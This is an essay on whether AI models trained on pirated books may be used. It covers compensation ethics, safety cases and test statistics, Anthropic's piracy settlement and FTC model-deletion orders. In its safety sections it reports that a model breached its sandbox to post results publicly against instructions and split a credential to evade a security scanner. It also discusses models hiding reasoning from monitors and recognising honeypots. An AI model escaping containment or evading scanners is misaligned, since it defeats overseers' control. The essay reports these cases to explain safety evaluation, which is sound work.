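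Copyright has much the same weakness. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that many working authors have transferred their copyright to publishers, labels or studios. It also cites a UK government assessment that most reported licensing deals are between large rights holders and large developers. The digital rights group EFF says that music labels and publishers frequently fail to share payments from such deals with artists. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new legal right over AI training but gives it to copyright holders, so many authors would benefit only if the company that owns their work chose to share the proceeds. Moral rights, such as the right to be named as a work's author, might suit creators better because they protect the author's connection to the work. But *Governing Copyright Responsibly* found no law or proposal in its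 sample that applied them to training data.

Bozenhard's alternative starts from what he calls *inspirational responsibility*, the responsibility creators bear for how they use other people's work. It has an aesthetic side and a moral side. Readers can praise James Joyce for what *Ulysses* does with Homer's *Odyssey*, and blame a plagiarist for hiding a source. They can also ask someone to justify reading a book of misogynistic jokes. An AI model isn't a person, so nobody can sensibly blame it or ask it for its reasons. Bozenhard believes creative life depends on people answering to one another in this way, and that this dependence justifies restricting machine learning but not human learning.

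He admits that he hasn't yet worked out what right would follow. Model L isn't a person either, so if the problem is that no one can hold a model responsible for what it learns, a licence doesn't obviously solve it. Somebody did choose the training data, however, and Bozenhard considers the reply that developers can answer for that choice. He worries that the responsibility might be spread across too many people. That may be true for a vast crawl of the web, but it is less plausible when a few executives approve a download from a pirate site.

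### What developers knew

Pritt (2025), a lawyer testifying to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted a Meta employee who wrote that "it’s the piracy (and us knowing and being accomplices) that’s the issue". Others at Meta worried that press coverage of a dataset they knew was pirated would weaken the company's position with regulators.

The Copyright Alliance (2026) argued in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the combined New York cases against OpenAI that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. *AI's Piracy Problem* (Kupferschmid, 2026) opens a four-part series for the Alliance with the slogan that you can't build an empire on stolen goods. The last part, *You Can't Steal Your Way to Fair Use*, invokes the doctrine of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse help to a party that behaved wrongly in the matter before it.

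These are an advocate's statements, and Judge Chhabria found much the same argument question-begging in *Kadrey*. His objection is fair in court, where the question is whether the copying was lawful. It does less to answer the moral complaint, because someone can be wrong to take books from a supplier with no right to supply them even if a judge later excuses the copying. The Alliance also makes an argument about effects in its brief, that a market for training licences exists and that developers harm it.

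### What people owe when they benefit from a wrong

People would hold the developer responsible because it did the taking. A claim against its customers requires a different principle. In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt defends the *beneficiary-pays principle*, which holds that people who benefit from someone else's wrongdoing, even involuntarily, can owe its victims something. The title comes from David Hume, who objected when a contractor repaired his house without his agreement and then charged him for it.

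Butt asks readers to imagine that a woman leaves £1,000 and a note telling a gardener to cut her hedge into a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the note, so the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour comes home delighted, having wanted a peacock and set aside £1,000 to pay for one. The woman then explains what happened. Butt thinks the neighbour should give her the £1,000. The neighbour didn't choose to receive the benefit but is now choosing to keep it, and Butt argues that people who condemn a wrong while refusing to give up what they gained from it are complicit in it, or at least not sufficiently opposed to it. He concedes that audiences divide sharply over the example.

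Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, deny that benefiting from a wrong is enough to create a special duty to its victims. If Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and disappears, Susan should return it. But if Bill and Susan meet in a café while escaping a terrorist's bomb and go on to found a lucrative business, they owe the people the bomb injured no more than any other rich people do. Barry and Wiens explain the difference by asking whether keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. It does in Susan's case, because John remains without his car, but keeping the business does not prolong the harm to the injured.

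Susan can have this duty even if she doesn't hold the original object. If Bill keeps John's car and gives Susan his own old one, John still has a claim on her, because the gift came out of what Bill gained by the theft. The duty can also exist when no one can say exactly who lost what. In a law firm that systematically holds women back, the men who win promotion may owe something to their female colleagues even if no one knows which woman would have got which job.

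The principle bears differently on three groups of people:

- **The developer.** It isn't an innocent beneficiary and owes the authors for what it did, whether or not Model P ever makes a profit. The principle matters more for an investor or a company that later buys the developer without having known about the piracy.
- **A business customer.** Suppose a hospital pays $400,000 for Model P when Model L would cost $500,000, and the difference is what Model P's developer saved on licences. That $100,000 looks like money the authors should have received, passed on as a discount. If the developer can't pay them, the hospital has some duty to do so.
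- **An ordinary user.** Someone who asks Model P for a recipe gains very little and keeps nothing from the authors. On Barry and Wiens's test this user probably owes them nothing. A person who sells hundreds of cheap novels written with Model P is closer to the men in the law firm.

What the hospital knew makes a large difference to what it owes. Barry and Wiens would excuse Susan from repaying some of the car's value if she had innocently made plans around it, but not if she had suspicions about where it came from. Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* reports the philosopher Avia Pasternak's stronger claim that people who choose to benefit from a wrong they could have avoided may owe the victims more than they gained. On that view, a hospital that read about the piracy and bought Model P for the discount could owe more than $100,000.

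Unterreiner thinks this goes too far, because it would also penalise a newspaper whose sales rise when it exposes an unjust president. On this account, people act wrongly when they voluntarily accept a benefit from injustice mainly for their own gain. A publisher who picks Model P because the pirated novels make it a better ghostwriter would therefore act wrongly, but a researcher who uses it to find out how models reproduce books would not.

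Critics of the beneficiary-pays principle ask why the hospital's $100,000 should go to novelists when other people need it far more. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, replies that innocent beneficiaries may have an extra reason to help the victims of the injustice they gained from. This claim is modest enough to be plausible, since it doesn't require the hospital to put novelists ahead of people in desperate need.

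Paying customers may also be complicit more directly, because their money rewards the developer and encourages rivals to copy it. This would be true even if nobody owed anything merely for benefiting. Anyone who thinks an author's novel counts, even though it made almost no difference to the model, can't easily excuse a customer on the grounds that one subscription makes almost no difference to a large developer.

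### Medical knowledge from Nazi crimes

Doctors have long argued about whether to use knowledge that came from murder. Copying a novel is far less serious, but the medical cases are a useful test because most of the usual reasons for refusing a benefit do not apply. The victims are dead, so nobody can pay them or ask their permission.

Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi who ran the University of Vienna's medical faculty after 1938, produced an anatomical atlas that some surgeons still consider the best of its kind. In 1998 a university inquiry reported that his institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 people executed under the Nazis, and it could not rule out that the atlas's artists had painted some of them. The atlas is out of print, but old copies remain in use. In 2014 Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon in St Louis, consulted one during an operation when she couldn't find the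 nerve causing her patient's pain, and it helped her find it.

Supporters of using Pernkopf's atlas argue that it helps living patients and that putting it away does nothing for the dead. Opponents reply that Pernkopf treated murdered people as material, and that surgeons who open the book treat them that way again. They add that other atlases exist, even if the pictures are less detailed. Joseph Polak, a rabbi and Holocaust survivor, concluded in 2017 that surgeons may use the atlas to save life or relieve suffering, provided they make its history known.

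At Dachau, Nazi doctors immersed prisoners in freezing water to study hypothermia, and dozens died. Some later researchers wanted to use the results to improve treatment. The American surgeon Robert Berger examined the records in 1990 and found the work so badly conducted that the data were worthless. If he was right, nothing useful is lost by refusing to use them. The choice was harder at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which in 1988 was studying the dangers of phosgene, an industrial gas that Nazi doctors had tested on prisoners. Supporters of using the Nazi data thought it might help protect people living near factories, but the agency's head, Lee Thomas, barred its use after scientists there protested.

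The beneficiary-pays principle is of little help here because it is about compensating victims. Unterreiner imagines a regime that exterminates a people, melts their belongings into gold and gives the gold to another group. Nobody is left to repay, yet it would seem wrong to spend the gold on a swimming pool. If so, a wrongful origin can count against enjoying a benefit even when refusing it repairs nothing. But a swimming pool is a luxury, and few people would call it wrong to spend the gold on medicine for a dying child. Polak also gives great weight to need in the conclusion about the atlas.

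A hospital that can get Model L for about the same price has no comparable need for Model P, so even a modest objection to Model P's origin should decide the matter. A hospital whose patients would suffer without Model P can use it and be open about where it came from. The complaint that refusal repairs nothing is also weaker for Model P than for the atlas, because many of the authors are alive and customers may get them paid by refusing to buy until the developer does so. But if the authors would prefer a share of the revenue to a boycott, refusing on their behalf could leave them worse off.

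## The view that the making is evidence about safety

People who treat a model's development as evidence want to know its history so that they can predict what it will do. They expect a model to cheat more often, including in situations nobody has tested, if its developer rewarded it for passing checks that were easy to cheat. They would object to either model if its developer had skipped half the safety checks, even though skipping them wrongs no author, but they don't object to Model P simply because its developer pirated the books.

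People who treat how a system was made as evidence about its safety agree in principle with people who judge only the finished system. Both think a system is acceptable if it behaves well enough, but they disagree about how much anyone can learn from testing alone.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers combine test results with other evidence in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case has a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

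Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a language model to draft answers to patients' questions about doses, with a pharmacist checking every draft. A short safety case might look like this:

- **Claim.** Fewer than one in 20,000 answers sent to patients will recommend a dangerous dose.
- **Argument.** The model recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than one draft in 1,000, and pharmacists catch at least 95% of those drafts.
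- **Evidence.** The chain has the model's results on several thousand test questions, and a trial in which researchers slipped dangerous drafts into pharmacists' ordinary work. It also has training records showing that the developer kept the test questions out of the training data.

Only the training records concern the process, but the test results mean little unless those records rule out contamination.

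A reviewer can also attack the argument without disputing any of the evidence. The pharmacists may have caught 95% of the planted drafts because their errors were obvious. If the model's own errors are subtler and pharmacists miss half of them, one answer in 2,000 could be dangerous.

### How many tests are enough

The case for looking beyond tests is partly statistical. If a model fails in a proportion *p* of cases, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate still plausible after a perfect run, a tester can set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

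After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below three in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million tests without a failure. If the model fails once, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests.

A developer can run three million tests if each is a short question whose answer a computer can check, but not if each is two days of work on a company's software that an expert then has to read through. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a service that handles a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

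The target in aviation is much harder to meet. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that the most critical aircraft software should fail less than once in a billion flying hours, while tests before release can generally show rates of only one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. They cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that testing to the aviation standard would take 114,155 years, or a billion hours. The 3/*n* rule requires three times as many hours, which would take about 340 years even with 1,000 computers running in parallel.

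The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than a thousand different questions. Users who look for failures will find them faster than random testing does, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what can happen when a model's use differs from its tests. The company gave staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, it told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub.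 Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so their record was poor evidence of how a more persistent model would behave. In another case, the model split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour, and the company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. But it discovered the problem by watching the model at work, which is a way of judging the product. Knowing about the process became useful when OpenAI looked for a remedy. It found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and that training them to retain instructions kept them well behaved for longer.

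Information about the process matters most when a fault is rare and testing is limited. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hidden fault makes a model do something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, and that 5% of models from careful developers and 40% of models from careless ones have the fault. A faulty model has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only slightly, from 5% to about 4.5% for the careful developer's model and from 40% to about 38% for the careless developer's. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the figures would be about 0.3% and 3%, and it would matter much less who made the model.

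The example works only because careful developers produce fewer faulty models. If they produced as many as careless developers, knowing how carefully a developer worked would not help a buyer judge whether a model was faulty. Software engineers have argued for decades about whether good processes lead to safe products.

### The dispute over certifying software

Hardware often fails at random as parts corrode or wear out, so engineers can estimate failure rates from experience with similar parts. Software fails because someone specified or designed it wrongly, not because it wears out, and experience with one program may be little help in predicting how often the next will fail.

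Since tests couldn't show the very low failure rates that regulators wanted, the bodies that write safety standards began setting requirements for how software is developed. Under DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, developers must meet a list of objectives that grows with the harm a failure could do. But DO-178B warns that meeting them doesn't establish the software's failure rate. IEC 61508, a general safety standard, has four safety levels. At the highest, a system in continuous use should have no more than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and developers of its software must follow the most rigorous process.

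Tom Maibaum and Alan Wassyng rejected this approach in *A Product-Focused Approach to Software Certification* (2008). They hold that the process should be irrelevant to certifying a product, and that certifiers should examine the software itself. Their view is appealing because a team can carry out every required step and still write a dangerous program, while a programmer who ignores the steps may write an excellent one. A certifier who has only checked that the steps were followed can't tell which kind of program the team has written.

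Habli and colleagues agree with much of this. They describe a large "inductive gap" between following a good process and having software that fails as rarely as it should. They quote the safety engineer Felix Redmill, who pointed out that the processes required at each level rest on value judgements, and that following them carefully doesn't necessarily achieve that level. John McDermid said the evidence didn't support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often, though he didn't consider his assessment conclusive. In the earlier example, nobody had shown that the careful developer's figure was 5% and the careless developer's 40%.

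Habli and colleagues still think a rigorous process gives people reason to trust the test results, mathematical proofs and other evidence it produces. They propose starting with what the software must do and explaining how each piece of evidence bears on that. Suppose a train's software must never open the doors while the train is moving. An analysis of the code that controls the doors is direct evidence. A record showing that the engineers analysed the same version they installed is evidence about the process, and without it the analysis might describe a different program.

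This answers Maibaum and Wassyng well, because even a certifier who cares only about the product has to know whether the test report is accurate and which version of the software it describes. It is a much weaker defence of certifying software by its process alone.

Both sides of the dispute have a stronger case when the product is a language model. Developers have far less experience linking particular training practices to failure rates, so it is even harder to infer safety from a good process. But training can also change what a test result means. Unlike ordinary programs, language models are trained by adjusting their weights to increase a reward. If that reward includes a safety measure, a model may learn to do well on the measure without becoming safer. Someone who sees only the test result can't tell whether this has happened.

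### What developers would have to show

Habli and Hawkins returned to the subject with other engineers in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case covers ethical issues such as privacy and equity alongside safety. An integrated one connects the technical evidence to the social setting, and a grounded one follows long-established safety practice.

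The BIG argument draws on AMLAS, an earlier method for systems that use machine learning. Under AMLAS, developers first state how the trained component must behave for the whole system to be safe. They then show that the training data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, justify how they trained the model, and test it against those requirements.

Feakins and colleagues want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They define a safety case as addressing whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context, so details of its training count only if they bear on how it will behave there. A safety case for a model that suggests code wouldn't automatically cover the same model after a hospital gave it access to patients' records.

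*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and counts designing, training and fine-tuning as development. When a company decides whether to start or continue training, it has no finished product to test, so it has to rely on process evidence: the training plan, the safeguards, earlier models and whatever the unfinished model has done so far.

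*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and tests to gather more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that a model does what its developers intend. How well smaller runs predict a larger one is uncertain.

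In September the company published general guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists what it should cover:

- **Alignment training.** Automated tools and people review the training data, and developers improve the graders that score the model. AI agents look for flawed training tasks in which a model could score well by cheating, and repair them.
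- **Containment.** Developers protect the sandbox and the systems around it with several layers of security, and keep attacking them to find weaknesses. They keep tamper-proof records of what models do during training, testing and internal use.
- **Monitoring.** Monitors look for known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically.

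The first item concerns how developers train the model, and the third concerns how the model behaves during training. Containment limits the damage if either goes wrong. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models.

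Under the guidelines, researchers should also investigate serious misbehaviour by repeating parts of the training with one element removed. These experiments could narrow the gap that Habli and colleagues described, because they would show which practices cause which faults. Without them, a reviewer may know that a team followed its training plan but have little idea whether the plan was good.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring unexpected behaviour. Another weakness is that the people who hold the vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the safety case, but mention only internal oversight bodies.

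In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage. The company contains models during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely when staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment at scale once the public has access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Once someone gives the order, a research job's model output must stop within 35 seconds. These measures could prevent a great deal of harm during training, but a model that stayed in its sandbox because it couldn't get out may still be dangerous to release.

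Even perfect compliance would not show that developers are following the right procedures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises a related doubt about an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Under the heading "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment", he complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody knows how to train a very capable model to be safe, a company could carry out its plan flawlessly and still produce a dangerous model.

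### Anthropic's chain-of-thought errors

The technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward system also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. The fullest criticism is *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Its readers disagreed about whether the error did any harm.

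Redwood lists two other incidents. A separate error during the training of Opus 4.6 exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic also exposed the chains of thought of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently because it hadn't decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

This weakens the evidence that the models behaved well, though it doesn't show that any of them misbehaved. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has learned to cheat at some task, and searches its reasoning for a plan to do so. If a cheating model would reveal its plan four times out of five, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%. If training has taught the model to keep such plans out of its reasoning, so that it would reveal them only one time in five, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. The investigator sees the same behaviour in both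 cases, and only the training history gives any reason to prefer the second figure.

Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after the first error in Opus 4.6. It estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks, and suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system received. If 8% of samples were faulty, the chance of drawing no faulty ones would be about one in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find, since 100 samples would catch a fault that affects 0.01% of them only about 1% of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, an inspector would need about 30,000 clean samples to rule out a fault that common. Redwood also proposes changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes, a check that a computer could run on a large scale.

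Redwood worries more that similar mistakes could spoil other safety measurements. Developers sometimes test a model with a *honeypot*, a staged opportunity to misbehave. If they accidentally train the model on honeypots, or on tasks that look like them, it may learn to recognise the staging, and later tests will make it look safer than it is. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of their work to AI systems, which may not detect them.

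Anthropic disclosed the larger error in a report on the risks of Mythos Preview, and said it affected only three kinds of training task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. That is some reassurance, but a model might carry a habit learned in office work into other tasks. One of Redwood's readers wondered whether the models now control what they write in their reasoning better on software engineering than on the affected tasks. Researchers could test this.

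Anthropic's risk assessment also relied little on chains of thought, as Redwood acknowledges, so the errors weakened it less than they would have weakened a safety case based mainly on reading the model's reasoning. Redwood doesn't consider these incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work, and believes the company takes more care over the measures it depends on. The errors are therefore good evidence that Anthropic failed to protect the chain of thought, but weaker evidence that it is careless in general.

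It is also unclear how much the errors changed the models. Redwood guesses in its essay that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but that these errors aren't the main cause. A model may not separate its private reasoning sharply from its answer, so rewards for the answer can shape the reasoning too. Anthropic could therefore have had much of the problem even without the three errors.

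Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently not basing rewards on its models' chains of thought. But *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's newer Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. A developer's good record with earlier models may therefore not carry over to the next one.

Outsiders know about these errors because Anthropic reported them, and Redwood thanks the company for doing so. If customers avoided developers that admit mistakes, they would favour those that hide their mistakes or never look for any. A training record with no reported errors is reassuring only if someone has looked hard for them.

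### Theft that leaves no trace

On this view, the chain-of-thought errors matter a great deal even though they took nothing from anyone, and piracy that wrongs thousands of authors may not matter at all. In the strict version of the two-model case, all the evidence that Model L is safe applies equally to Model P, so learning about the piracy shouldn't change any prediction.

Supporters might reply that piracy reveals something about the company. Managers who ignore copyright when it is inconvenient may treat safety rules the same way, and a company that hides where it got its training data can't easily prove that it kept test questions out of that data. These suspicions are reasonable in the loose version of the case, but they justify only an inspection of the company's safety work. If the inspectors find that the work was excellent, the suspicions mostly disappear, even though the company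 still hasn't paid the authors whose work it pirated.

Sometimes the evidence favours the developer that took more data. A pirated library can be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and so meet all of AMLAS's requirements for training data. When Fan and colleagues removed websites that had barred AI crawlers from the training data, their model got worse at some kinds of factual question. Li's model for reading clinical trials was slightly less accurate without the restricted articles. Someone who cares about the process only as evidence of performance would have to count the developers' restraint as a small point against each model.

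A developer could follow the BIG argument's advice on balance and add a claim that it treated authors fairly. The safety case would then include the theft, but as a separate ethical issue rather than as evidence about behaviour. Supporters of this view would need some other reason for including it, because the authors did not complain that the model might malfunction, and they would still object if the company proved that Model P was perfectly safe.

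## The view that a wrong in the making creates a debt

On this view, the company behind Model P can answer the authors' complaint by settling what it owes them, and may then keep running the model. Similarly, a garage may hold a repaired car until the owner pays the bill, but once the owner pays, nobody objects to the car going back on the road.

If a company trains a model on pirated books, the obvious way to compensate the authors is with money. But authors can't claim money if they don't know that the company took their books, so the company may also owe them disclosure. It may have to delete the pirated files too, since it could otherwise train another model on them.

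People who judge only the finished system could accept all this as a matter between the company and the authors, and they would not see a refusal to pay as a reason to stop using Model P. On the debt view, however, the company has no right to keep earning money from the model while the authors go unpaid.

People who think a wrongful origin counts in itself will say that payment comes too late. Lawyers distinguish a *property rule*, under which nobody may take a thing unless its owner agrees, from a *liability rule*, under which the taker keeps the thing and pays a price set by a court. The debt view amounts to a liability rule. A novelist who would have refused every offer from an AI company gets money but no chance to refuse. Supporters accept this because a strict property rule would let any one of millions of authors stop a model to which each contributed almost nothing. They can also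 favour charging deliberate takers more than the market price, so that pirating books costs more than buying them.

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The largest debt of this kind so far arose in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic over books it had copied without permission, some from pirate sites and others by scanning print books it had bought. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately, in an opinion that Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) quotes at length.

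Alsup held that copying books to train language models was fair use and called the use "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who wants to become a writer and studies books to produce something different.

He allowed the scanning on other grounds. Anthropic destroyed each print book after scanning it, so the number of copies stayed the same, and he saw no evidence that the company had shown or sold the scans to outsiders. By contrast, users of the file-sharing service Napster had added millions of copies for other people to download.

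Anthropic kept the pirated books in a permanent library for general use, and Alsup held that the company had no right to put them there. Unlike Judge Chhabria in *Kadrey*, he treated the library as a separate use, so his finding that training was fair use didn't excuse the library.

The debt in *Bartz* came from how Anthropic got and kept the books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys a second-hand novel and scans it for training owes the novelist nothing, although the novelist never agreed to this and earns nothing from a second-hand sale. The ruling gave authors a strong claim over piracy but none over training itself.

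### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated library before trial. Alsup had already let the case proceed as a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so losing could have cost Anthropic an enormous sum. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) gives the number of works as 482,460 and the payment as about $3,000 for each, before costs are deducted.

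US copyright law lets owners win *statutory damages* without proving a loss. The notice to authors gave the range as $200 to $150,000 per work. The most common award is $750. The settlement pays about four times that amount, which is about one-fiftieth of the maximum. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at $750 per work and more than $72 billion at the maximum.

Many authors objected that $3,000 was too little. Martínez-Olguín replied that they might have lost at trial, and that even a win could have led to years of appeals. A multi-billion-dollar verdict might have been vulnerable, because courts have questioned whether a large class can constitutionally collect statutory damages on that scale.

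Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who divided the money left after lawyers' fees and other costs by the 440,490 works claimed and got about $3,127 per work. If a publisher still holds rights to a book and also files a claim, the publisher and author usually split the money equally, so the author gets roughly $1,560. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement list and could receive about $21 million.

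The settlement also shows why disclosure matters. The administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 possible claimants, and by April 2026 people had filed claims for 91.3% of the works. Writer Beware cites estimates that fewer than 10% of people usually take part in class actions.

Many authors still received nothing. The pirate datasets held millions of books, but the settlement covers only those that had a standard book number and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. A novelist's moral complaint is no weaker because the publisher forgot to register the book. The excluded authors keep the right to sue, though without registration they would find it much harder to win damages.

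Anthropic had to destroy its pirated copies of the books on the list, but it didn't have to change or delete any model. One objector asked for the models' deletion, and others wanted licensing schemes or credit for sources in Claude's answers. Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond the settlement. The order quotes Anthropic's statement that it had not trained any commercially released language model on any part of either pirated dataset. If that is true, Anthropic's products are not like Model P, and deleting them would have destroyed nothing made from those pirated copies. The case leaves open what a developer would owe if it had trained the model it sells on pirated copies.

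The payment also did not buy Anthropic a licence. Authors gave up their claims over past copying, but kept any claim about what Claude writes and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Silicon Canals reports that Alsup's fair use ruling still stands but doesn't bind other courts, and that Anthropic is paying in four instalments ending in September 2027. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent. Three appeals followed in August, two over lawyers' fees and one from an author who objected to the payments and the exclusions, so some authors may wait a long time for their money.

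### The FTC's deletion orders

A court or regulator can also act against the model itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, introduced *model deletion* in 2019 in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The consultancy had collected data on around 50 million Facebook users through an app that falsely claimed not to collect identifying information. The FTC's final order gave the firm ten days to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived from it "in whole or in part". The firm also had to name, under oath, everyone with whom it had shared the data.

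The first deletion order may have led to very little deletion. The Hill reported in *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* that Cambridge Analytica had closed in 2018. The FTC also settled with Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app, and Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, requiring them to destroy the data and any work based on it.

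The agency then used similar wording against companies that were still in business. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the main orders:

| Company | Data at fault | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos that a storage app used to train face recognition, after misleading users about their control over this and about deletion | Photos from closed accounts, and models developed with users' photos |
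| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Children's personal information from a weight-loss app | The information, and models developed with it |
| Edmodo (2023) | Children's data from an education platform | The data, and models developed with it |
| Ring (2023) | Customers' recordings from home security cameras | The recordings, and models developed by reviewing and labelling them, unless this was technically infeasible |
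| Rite Aid (2024) | Photos and videos of shoppers from a face recognition system that wrongly identified people as criminals | The photos and videos, and any models derived from them |
| Avast (2024) | Browsing data that the company sold after promising to block tracking | The data, and any models or software based on it |

Orders against the data brokers X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics use much the same language. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains the reasoning behind the Everalbum order: a model's abilities come from the data it learned from, so removing only the photos would have left the company with much of what it gained.

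The FTC has not always insisted on this. In 2019 it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented partly because the fine left Google with an algorithm that the data had made more valuable. In 2023 the agency accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, but let the company keep the models it had already trained on them. Amazon only had to stop using deleted recordings to create or improve models.

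No court had ruled on model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote, because the companies involved had settled or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, not contested the order. Private litigants have begun to ask for deletion too. The *New York Times* wants a court to have OpenAI's GPT models destroyed, citing a section of the Copyright Act that lets judges order the destruction of articles "by means of which" someone can make unlawful copies. Whether that section applies depends partly on how much of the newspaper's text the models can reproduce.

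The FTC may be losing interest in ordering companies to delete data and algorithms. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people see these remedies as "the more extreme measures", and Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that the agency could drop them. The agency has already set aside an order against the AI company Rytr, which Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* connects to a White House plan directing the agency to review any order that unduly burdens AI innovation. But the FTC still orders companies to delete data. *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a June order requiring a company to delete unnecessary data after a breach exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students.

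### Deletion for the making and deletion for the use

In a 2025 review for the online journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski explains the legal scholar Christina Lee's argument that the FTC has been using two different remedies under one name. Deletion takes away what a company gained when the agency objects to how it got its training data, but works like a product recall when the agency objects to the harm a model does in use.

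If Model P and Model L both gave patients dangerous advice, a regulator would have the same reason to recall both, even though only Model L's developer had paid for its books. The piracy could justify deleting Model P but not Model L.

A recall requires only a pattern of hazardous defects, not wrongdoing. Regulators can start with a mild measure, such as a warning label or a small repair, then halt production and order refunds if that fails. The FTC's orders about training data have no such steps.

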